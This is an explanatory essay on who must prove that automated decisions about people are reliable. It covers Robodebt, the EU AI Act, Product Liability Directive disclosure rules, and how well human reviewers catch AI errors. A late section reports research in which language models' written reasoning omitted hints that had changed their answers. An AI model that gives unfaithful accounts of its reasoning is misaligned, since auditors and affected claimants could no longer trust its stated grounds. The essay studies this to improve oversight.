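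Both rulings apply to essentially automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but not detecting financial fraud. A person who is significantly affected by such a decision, and believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation that used the system for an explanation. The explanation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

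Like the US notice rules, Article 86 concerns stated reasons. The Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy and the quality of training data, deal with system evidence. They apply to every lender's model, not just models that use age.

Article 86 and most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. During 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the requirements for uses such as credit scoring until December 2, 2027. The delay covers the provisions that define a high-risk system, but not Article 86. The right may therefore already be in force but apply to few systems. For now, a rejected applicant in Europe would do better to rely on the GDPR.

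## Who has to produce the evidence

A rejected applicant may know exactly why a lender turned her down but be unable to show that the reason was bad, because the lender has the model and its test records. If she sues and nobody produces those records, the party with the burden of proof, usually the applicant, loses.

Who has the burden of proof can matter more than the standard of proof. At the hypothetical agency where 27% of flags are right, a flagged claimant is 73% likely to be honest. If clear and convincing evidence means 75% certainty, the agency can't prove fraud and the claimant can't prove her honesty, so whichever of them has the burden loses. Under the preponderance standard, moving the burden of persuasion changes the outcome only when the evidence is exactly balanced. But under a rule that anyone who sends no documents owes the money, a claimant who sends none loses whatever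 the standard, because the rule settles the case before anyone weighs the evidence.

### Robodebt

Australia's government applied such a rule from 2015, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services compared tax records with the income people reported while on benefits. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave one total for a whole year. If a person did not explain a mismatch, the department spread the total evenly over the period of employment and treated the average as the person's actual fortnightly income.

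In this invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $200 in that fortnight. A review starts whenever the totals don't match. The second person claims for half the year and the others for all of it.

| Earnings | Average per fortnight | Real overpayment | Overpayment after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 every fortnight, all reported | $400 | $0 | No review |
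| $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing while on the benefit | $1,000 | $0 | $5,200 |
| $2,400 every other fortnight, once reported as $2,300 | $1,200 | $0 | $6,500 |
| $400 every other fortnight, none reported | $200 | $1,300 | $0 |

The second person was entitled to the full $500 in each of her 13 fortnights on the benefit. Averaging treats her as earning $1,000 in each of them, which would have cut her benefit to $100, so it produces a debt of $5,200 (13 × $400). The third person's slip made no difference because she was due nothing in a fortnight when she earned over $1,200, but averaging also removes her benefit from the other fortnights. In the last row, averaging misses a real overpayment.

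Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for a later inquiry, reports in The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that less than 3% of people on youth payments who had income had a stable income over the year, compared with 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments.

Deanna Amato resembled the second person in the table. She worked full time for the first half of the 2011–12 tax year, then became a student and claimed a student benefit. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), the department divided her $24,811 in earnings by 366 days and multiplied by 14, giving $949.05 a fortnight. It substituted this figure for the income she had reported, calculated a debt of $2,924.28, and added a penalty of about 10%. The debt was larger than the $2,882.20 she had received because an officer had included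 a fortnight for which the department had paid her nothing.

Amato knew none of this. The department was writing to an address she had left in 2014, and one of its letters came back marked "return to sender". An officer phoned on two consecutive days and left messages. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), the officer then noted, "Because customer failed to answer both attempts, match data will be applied". The department's instructions allowed officers to use averaged tax data, but they could use the fortnightly income a person had reported only if someone had verified it. In September 2018 the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87.

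After she sued, the department used its legal powers to ask her employer and her bank for records. The employer answered in 7 days and the bank in 14. The records showed that she had received $1.48 too much in one fortnight, and that the department still owed her $482.83 for another.

The government conceded the case in November 2019. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes the court orders, which were made with the government's consent. They stated that the department had "no probative material" to support its assumption of even earnings, and that its conclusion that Amato owed a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), her lawyers had also argued that the scheme unlawfully reversed the burden of proof. The government's concessions covered the averaging, the penalty and the seizure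 of the refund, but did not expressly cover the burden. The two points are closely related, however, because if neither an average nor silence is evidence of a debt, an agency with nothing else can win only if the other side has to disprove the debt.

A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" (preface, in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The report described Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The government had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

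An agency that bears the burden can succeed despite some gaps in the evidence. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025), a man had under-reported his income throughout the year he was on a youth benefit. For some of his pay, the records no longer showed whether he had earned it in the fortnight he received it or the one before. He argued the department should ignore that pay. The court disagreed and let a debt of $806.16 stand. The department knew he had received the money and had reported too little, which is much more than it knew about Amato.

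### Needing evidence to get evidence

Amato's lawyers could at least see the department's calculation, but people who challenge a commercial model often can't see how it produced its result. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines 13 disputes in the United States and Canada, some of them groups of related cases. They include the Michigan fraud litigation, the challenges to the DNA program TrueAllele, and Eric Loomis's appeal over his risk scores. Others concern hiring software, tenant screening, visa decisions, health insurance and copyright.

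In many of these disputes, the claimant could get a company's evidence before trial only by showing that she needed it, and she often could not show that without the evidence. Judges refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties fought over it. In *State v. Pickett*, one of the exceptions, the defence could point to an audit of the code of a similar program, FST. The audit had found that FST left out some weakly informative DNA data, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have learned this from the program's documentation, and the audit was possible only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered disclosure of FST's code.

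Sometimes there is little evidence to disclose. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people challenging a program that set budgets for disability care in Idaho got full access to it and learned that the state had never tested it for accuracy or bias. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit over hiring software, the judge accepted the company's statement that it had no data evaluating its model for bias. The burden of proof affects how much evidence about a system exists, because a company that has to prove its system is reliable will lose without tests, whereas if claimants have to prove it is unreliable, a company that never tests it leaves them with less to find.

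Cen and colleagues chose the cases from their own knowledge, a casebook, news reports and legal searches, so the study can't measure how often claimants get stuck. It is better evidence of how they get stuck, and its proposed remedy is a test for judges:

1. The judge compares what each side has, including models, data, documents, usage logs, expertise and computing power. The request fails if the claimant could already prove her case, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
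2. The judge identifies the least access that would let her reproduce the elements of her claim, such as permission to run sample applications through a hiring program. She can ask for something else if its benefit to her, divided by its risk to the company, is at least as high.
3. The company can offer a substitute that serves the same purpose with no worse a ratio. It can also keep its evidence secret and accept an adverse inference, which lets the factfinder draw an unfavourable conclusion from its absence.

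Comparing ratios can rule out a request whose extra benefit exceeds its extra risk. Suppose the minimum access has a benefit of 60 and a risk of 15, a ratio of 4. A broader request with a benefit of 100 and a risk of 30 has a ratio of 3.3, so it fails, even though it adds 40 in benefit and only 15 in risk. The first step may also bring back some of the circularity, because a judge has to guess whether evidence that no outsider has seen would prove the claim. Still, the test would stop a company from winning just by calling everything confidential.

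### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) contains a stronger version of the adverse inference. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

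Suppose a program recommends the wrong dose of a drug and injures a patient. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect the manufacturer's trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the program was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

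"Plausible" is a much lower threshold than proof, so more claimants should be able to get the evidence they need. But the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. Financial loss or discrimination alone is not enough, so a wrongly refused loan or a false benefit debt would normally fall outside it.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have covered more of these cases. It applied to fault-based claims, including discrimination claims where national law allowed them. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, they could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would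 withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Existing EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. Claims about other kinds of wrong AI decisions mostly have to rely on national law and data protection rules.

### Why the deployer might bear the burden

The deployer is the organisation that uses a system to make decisions about people. One reason to make the deployer produce the evidence is that it usually has it or can get it. Courts already relax a claimant's duty to produce evidence in some accident cases where the defendant is better placed to explain what happened.

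This reason has limits. A benefit claimant knows better than the agency why she left a job or what she meant by an answer on a form, so it's fair to ask her. And some deployers know little about their own systems. The Houston school district used a program called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss, but the developer would not show the code to the teachers or the district.

Nevertheless, the decision to use the program was the district's, not the teachers'. A buyer can make test results a condition of the contract or buy something else, but the people the program is used to judge have neither option.

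The deployer can also reduce errors most cheaply. If a proper validation study costs $200,000 and the agency handles 100,000 claims, the study costs $2 per claim. It would be absurd to expect a claimant disputing a $2,900 debt to pay for a similar study herself. Evidence about an individual case can also be cheaper for the agency to get. In Amato's case, two letters were enough to get the information the department had expected her to find about a job she had held six years earlier.

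Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that an institution that justifies a decision by a claim about a person must support that claim, and not only the score behind it. Their main example is an employer whose model predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer rejects those applicants automatically. Even accurate forecasts wouldn't measure diligence, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or better offers. Nor would they show that rejecting people with low scores improves recruitment. The employer needs separate evidence for each of these claims, and applicants shouldn't have to prove they are diligent when nobody has measured their diligence.

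Mukundan and colleagues derive this duty from *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 ruling in which India's Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy. Under that ruling, the state must show that an interference with privacy is lawful, has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. They argue that if a measure depends on an inference about people to achieve its aim, it is proportionate only if evidence supports that inference. They propose extending the ruling, particularly to private companies, which goes beyond current law. When the evidence is too weak, they want the institution to gather more, narrow its use of the score or stop relying on it. They add that uncertainty "must not be treated as proof of an adverse personal attribute", a rule that Michigan's fraud findings broke.

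### Cost, secrecy and lost benefits

An agency that has to write to an employer before demanding repayment will leave some small debts uncollected, and a small lender may not be able to afford a validation study. Vendors can lower the cost by sharing general test results among their customers, but each customer still has to check that the results apply to its own cases. The burden can also vary with what is at stake. Robodebt's officers already dropped provisional debts of $50 or less, so the department accepted that some debts weren't worth pursuing.

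Companies also object that proving a system's reliability would expose their trade secrets. The judge in the Houston case declined to order disclosure of the code, but wrote that if a public agency's use of secret algorithms denied people due process, the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". On this view, the deployer can keep the secret but then can't use the score against anyone. It can also reveal its error rates without revealing its code. When the code is essential, as it was for finding FST's flaw, an independent expert can inspect it under a court order. But inspection may not be enough. The teachers' expert had far more access to the EVAAS code than any teacher, but still could not reproduce the scores, because each one depended on the results of every other teacher.

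The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer. Suppose an agency's staff wrongly deny 10% of 10,000 valid claims a year, and a new program would wrongly deny only 6%. A year of testing would mean 400 more wrongful denials. Mukundan and colleagues reply that a benefit that depends on an inference should count only as far as evidence supports the inference. Before the tests, nobody knows whether the program's rate is 6% or 14%, and if it is 14%, waiting prevents 400 wrongful denials. That uncertainty is a good reason to test, but if the rate turns out to be 6%, 400 people will have been wrongly denied because of the delay.

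An agency can reduce this loss by having the program score live claims while staff still make the decisions. This produces evidence without denying anyone benefits on an untested score. The agency could also let the program approve claims before letting it deny them. The agency bears most of the cost of a wrong approval, so there is less reason to demand strong evidence first.

### The charge of a double standard

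Few agencies test how reliable their caseworkers are, and Michigan's investigators were often wrong too. If an agency has to prove that its software is reliable but not that its staff are, it may keep using staff even when they are less reliable than the software.

Mukundan and colleagues accept the point and conclude that human procedures need equivalent scrutiny. They would compare a system with the feasible alternatives, including existing practice. Equivalent scrutiny doesn't have to take equal effort. An agency can run a program on 1,000 old files in an afternoon, but caseworkers would need weeks to decide them again. Testing software is also more useful than testing caseworkers, because a single fault can affect every case the software handles, whereas different caseworkers make partly different mistakes.

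That last difference is smaller when staff follow a script. Robodebt was only partly automated, and a compliance officer formally decided that Amato owed money. The officer checked the records on the screen, made the calls and applied the average, as her instructions required. A burden that applied only to decisions by AI might not have covered the scheme, since the calculation was simple division and a person approved the result. It would be safer to require the agency to support any penalty or demand with evidence, whether a program, an officer or both produced it.

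## Which of these norms can be turned into checks

An agency that has to support its penalties with evidence may claim that it did so, and someone outside the agency then needs a way to find out. A norm is useful for this if it passes four tests:

1. It can be measured, so two competent people who apply it to the same material get roughly the same answer.
2. An outsider can verify it, with access that a court or regulator could realistically order.
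3. It is hard to satisfy in form only, by producing paperwork without doing the work behind it.
4. It reflects the costs of error, so it demands more before a fourfold penalty than before a phone call.

The scores in this table are judgments, and some are debatable.

| Norm | Measurable | Outsider can verify | Hard to satisfy in form only | Reflects costs of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
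| Completeness checklist | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Individualized evidence | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Best explanation | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Validation report | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Certainty grade | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Accurate reasons | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Group sufficiency | Yes | Partly | No | No |

To check a calibrated threshold, an auditor can investigate a random sample of the claims that scored above it and count the frauds. The threshold follows from how harmful each of the two errors is. Calibration alone is easy to fake, because a program can give every claimant the base rate. But where 2% of claims are fraudulent, such a program would never reach a 91% threshold, so it would penalise nobody. The check can still fail if investigators tend to confirm whatever the program flags, because its high scores will then look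 accurate even when they aren't.

A completeness checklist is the easiest norm to verify, since it only involves checking whether a file contains items such as the employer's reply. But staff can still tick a box after a call nobody answered, or accept an incorrect reply. An agency can require more facts for a penalty than for a repayment, but a list of facts doesn't determine how strong the evidence for each one must be.

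To check for individualized evidence, a reviewer can ask whether a record would exist if the claimant had not worked that week. This usually separates a pay slip from her age or address. However, one weak item, such as a bank deposit that a program misread, would be enough to pass, and the check is no stricter when the agency wants to impose a penalty than when it wants to make a phone call.

Comparing explanations is the hardest of these norms to measure. Two reviewers could rank the agency's explanation and the claimant's differently without either making an obvious mistake. An outsider can at least check whether the agency considered honest mistake as an explanation and whether its own explanation conflicts with the file. Because a language model can now write a fluent explanation for every flag, a written explanation is weaker evidence than it used to be that anyone compared the alternatives.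 The norm adapts somewhat to the stakes, since a criminal conviction requires guilt to be the only plausible explanation, not just the best one.

Readers may be unable to check the numbers in a validation report without the code and data, as the leakage in the civil war papers shows. A vendor can also test its program on easy claims or complete files. An overall accuracy figure gives the same weight to a false accusation and a missed fraud. A new test that an auditor runs on the agency's own claims would be a much better check than a report.

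Reviewers who grade the certainty of evidence must give a reason for each downgrade, so outsiders can challenge their judgments. Two reviewers can still reasonably choose different grades for the same evidence, and a vendor grading its own studies could overlook a flaw. Reviewers consider the consequences of error mainly when deciding whether an estimate is precise enough.

Someone with access to a model can check whether a lender's stated reasons are accurate by changing a factor and running the model again. A lender passes this check if it reports its reasons truthfully, even if they are absurd. Outsiders rarely have access to the model, and they may disagree with the lender about which reasons are "principal".

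Group sufficiency is easy to calculate from the outcomes and each person's group, but most lenders are not allowed to ask which group an applicant belongs to. A program can satisfy it perfectly by giving everyone their group's base rate as a score. The condition is also the same whatever the score is used for.

No norm passes all four tests. The two best are calibration and completeness, and an agency should use both, because a calibrated score can be based on a nearly empty file and the evidence in a complete file can still be weak.

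### When a record can answer a question

Checking a single decision usually depends on the agency's records. This is harder when an AI agent, a program that chooses its own sequence of steps, has done some of the work. The agent's logs may not contain what a court needs to know. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a criterion for when a record is adequate.

A record E is adequate for a yes-or-no finding D about particular events only if some procedure can take E and return the correct answer to D in every case that D covers. Two possible histories are enough to show that a record fails, if both would leave that same record but D is true in one and false in the other. Any procedure would give the same answer for both histories, so it would be wrong about one of them.

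Suppose an agent at a benefit agency keeps this log:

| Time | Action | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Read wage record | Yes |
| 09:00:05 | Read claimant's reply | Yes |
| 09:00:09 | Queue penalty notice | Yes |
| 09:10:09 | Send penalty notice | Yes |

A court wants to know whether a person could have stopped the notice. In one possible case, an officer with the power to cancel it had it on her screen for most of those ten minutes. In another, it waited in the queue of an officer who was on leave, and nobody else could cancel it. Both cases produce the same log, so the court cannot use the log to determine whether anyone could have stopped the notice.

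Janssen argues that an adequate record must include two things missing from this log. The first is a label connecting each event or person to the relevant legal category, such as "officer with authority to cancel penalties". The second is the relation on which the answer depends, in this case between the officer's authority and this notice at the time. An entry showing that officer 14 had authority to cancel penalties all day and opened the notice at 09:01:30 would supply both. The court would then know that she had over eight minutes, but not whether that was enough time to read the file.

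In Janssen's example, one agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed, but the second agent must not pass on what the first has read. A log of the two actions can't show whether the second agent did this unless it also traces where the message's content came from. Making the log tamper-proof or recording more actions of the same kind would not help.

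The criterion is necessary but not sufficient, since a record can have every label and link and still be false. It is also close to a truism, because nobody can read an answer from a record that doesn't contain it. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if the logs in use already held this information. He has designed an experiment in which expert panels would try to answer the same questions from different kinds of record, but it has no results yet. In the meantime, the criterion is a good way to specify a log. Before buying a system, an agency can list the questions a court is likely to ask and check that the log would contain the answers.

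The criterion excludes fairness, robustness and other properties that depend on many cases, because system evidence requires samples, whereas case evidence can be checked from records. Suppose one program flags 5% of honest claimants in every group, and another flags 4% in one group and 14% in another. Both could treat a particular claimant identically and leave identical logs, so her record could not show which program was fair. A log of every decision would help only if someone also found out which claimants were honest. The result would still be an estimate with a margin of error, and someone would have to decide how large a gap was acceptable.

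### A review of the fraud flag

At the hypothetical agency with 10,000 claims, the program flags 670, of which 27% are right. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed fraud, a review could work like this:

| Step | What the agency needs | Who does it | Who checks it | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required facts | Wages for each week, what the claimant reported, the employer's reply, and her explanation or proof that the question reached her | Caseworker | A second officer, before any penalty | Ask for what is missing, and impose no penalty without it |
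| Validation | A recent test of this version of the program on the agency's own claims | Testers independent of the vendor and the fraud unit | Outside auditor | Use flags only to start inquiries |
| Threshold | A probability above 50% for repayment and above 91% for a penalty | Legislature or agency head sets the figures, and the second officer applies them | Outside auditor | Ask for repayment only, or close the case |
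| Stated reasons | The weeks and amounts, the evidence of intent, and why an honest mistake fits the file less well | Second officer | Appeal tribunal | Return the case to the caseworker |

A flag alone is below both thresholds, so it can only start an inquiry. In the earlier example, calls to employers produced apparent proof that about 95 people had hidden jobs, and about 90 of them had committed fraud. Those 95 can face a penalty if their files are complete. Among the other 575, the probability of fraud is about 16%, so the agency closes their cases and accepts that it has missed 90 frauds.

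The auditor must then check whether at least 91% of penalties are right. With only 95 penalties, she can reinvestigate all of them. At a much larger agency, she could reinvestigate a random sample of 300 and pass the agency if no more than 18 were wrong. An agency with 9% of its penalties wrong would pass about 4% of the time, and one with 5% wrong would pass about 82% of the time. A sample of 32 with no errors allowed would catch the first agency almost as often, but it would also fail the second about four times in five.

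The auditor should sample each main type of evidence separately, because an average can hide weak cases. Suppose half of the penalties rest on pay slips and are right 99% of the time, and the other half rest on employers' memories and are right 85% of the time. The average is 92%, so the agency would pass a 91% threshold, although it should not have imposed any penalties in the second group. Mukundan and colleagues also suggest asking whether an action would be justified across the whole range of possibilities consistent with the evidence. If 95 of 100 sampled penalties were right, the 95% range would be about 89% to 98%, so the sample would not show that the agency meets the threshold.

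The testers need different samples to validate the program. To estimate the share of correct flags to within five percentage points, they need to investigate about 300 flags, or about 210 if there are only 670. Missed fraud is much harder to measure. Only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged claims are fraudulent, and a random sample of 300 would contain none of them more often than not. The agency would have to investigate thousands of unflagged claims to get a useful estimate. It could reasonably decide not to, since missed fraud is the less serious error here, but then it shouldn't advertise what share of fraud the program catches.

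Investigators should not know which claims the program flagged, so the testers need to mix in some unflagged ones. Good records make the work quicker. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes a format in which a system records the source of each claim, along with a digital fingerprint of that source, so an auditor can repeat the check later. This works well for confirming that a wage figure matches a payroll record, but not that the record is right. If a language model did the original check, repeating it may give a different answer, because the output of commercial models can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness.

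Mukundan and colleagues recommend that an institution state in advance what it will do if its evidence fails. The options include narrowing the use, gathering more evidence, withdrawing the claim and reconsidering past decisions. If an audit finds that penalties based on employers' memories are often wrong, the agency should stop imposing them and reopen the earlier ones.

### How well human reviewers catch errors

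Having an officer review each flag may not be enough on its own. Suppose the officer clears 60% of the honest claimants and mistakenly clears 10% of the fraudulent ones. That leaves 196 honest and 162 fraudulent claimants, so 45% of the remaining flags are right, still less than a preponderance. To reach 91%, the officer would have to clear about 97% of the honest claimants.

The available experiments give little reason to expect that. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Those without help got 49% right. Suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time raised this by 27 percentage points. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the easy questions, which caseworkers usually got right on their own, though that comparison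 included only four easy questions. Caseworkers also ignored some good advice, getting 65% of hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits and don't decide claims, but the same problem could easily affect those who do.

Reviewers may be particularly poor at correcting a machine that is too harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. Half were told that the mark came from a colleague and half that it came from an AI. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the fair mark after statistical adjustment (about 14% in the raw averages) than those who thought it came from a colleague. When the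 mark was too high, the label made no clear difference. The effect was only about 0.3 points, but the teachers could see which answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. A wrong fraud flag is also too harsh, and it is usually much harder to spot.

Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that stricter settings on face recognition programs produced fewer false matches, but people were worse at catching the ones that remained. Clearer displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface for people checking the work of AI agents, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not noticeably more accurate.

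However, reviewers don't simply obey. *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine-generated risk scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded middling ones. When they disagreed with a score, they often said the algorithm relied too much on past records. The transcripts are better evidence of what happens at work than an online test, but they can't show whether the caseworkers were right. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so nobody really knows how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

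An agency can test its own reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, and that managers compare how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. At the hypothetical agency, 73% of flags are wrong, so an officer who clears only 5% of them is not really reviewing. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate of corrections does not prove good oversight. An officer who cleared 73% of flags at random would match the program's error rate, but 73% of the remaining flags would still be wrong. Planted cases would expose this, provided the errors in them are as hard to spot as real ones and some of the cases are real frauds that the officer should not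 clear.

### Gaming and written reasoning

Any of these measurements can become less reliable once people's jobs depend on it. If managers expect officers to overrule 20% of flags, officers can meet the target by clearing the files that are quickest to close. An agency that knows which month the auditor will sample can be careful in that month. It can also reduce appeals by making them harder to file, so a low number may mean only that people did not know how to appeal or were afraid to.

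The auditor can make gaming harder by choosing the sample herself after the decisions are final, varying what she looks at, and judging the agency on reinvestigated outcomes instead of its own paperwork. None of this is foolproof, but an agency that doesn't know which penalties she will reinvestigate has a good reason to get all of them right.

A further problem is that a language model's written reasoning can look complete and still leave out what decided its answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can't be relied on as a record of why a model flagged someone. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When a hint had changed the answer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model,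 the figure was 39%. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

A model could therefore cite a claimant's pay slips when her address caused the flag. To check, an auditor can change the address, run the model again several times and see how often the flag disappears. In the review above, the agency does not need the model's reasoning to be faithful, because the second officer has to justify the penalty from the facts in the file. The agency loses that protection if the officer just copies the model's explanation into the letter.

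### What banks and European agencies must do

Banks have the longest experience of checking models. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on model risk since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the older guidance's main ideas of validation, monitoring and independent challenge. Under the new guidance, banks should compare a model's predictions with what happened. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

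A benefit agency could copy most of this, but the guidance is a weak rule. It sets no error rates, leaving each bank to choose its own. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software, so it would not cover a bank's version of Michigan's logic trees. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

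The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on high-risk systems, which probably include a benefit agency's fraud flag. The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud applies to its entry on credit scoring, not the one on public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) give the example of a system that flags benefit applications for a human to investigate, and treat it as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

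The logging rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically, so that others can trace how it worked and identify risks. Janssen notes that the rule does not clearly require the labels and links that would let a court answer a particular question. The agent's four-line log might satisfy the rule. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for a case like Deanna Amato's, in which the Australian government took her tax refund in 2018 over benefits from 2011–12.

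The oversight rule is more demanding. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An auditor can check training records and whether the stop button works, but neither rule sets a share of errors that overseers must catch. An agency could therefore meet the formal requirements even if its reviewers miss most wrongful flags. Planting errors would be a good way for regulators to test whether the oversight is effective.

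These duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. That exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but a private lender that never significantly changes the design of its existing model could remain exempt indefinitely.
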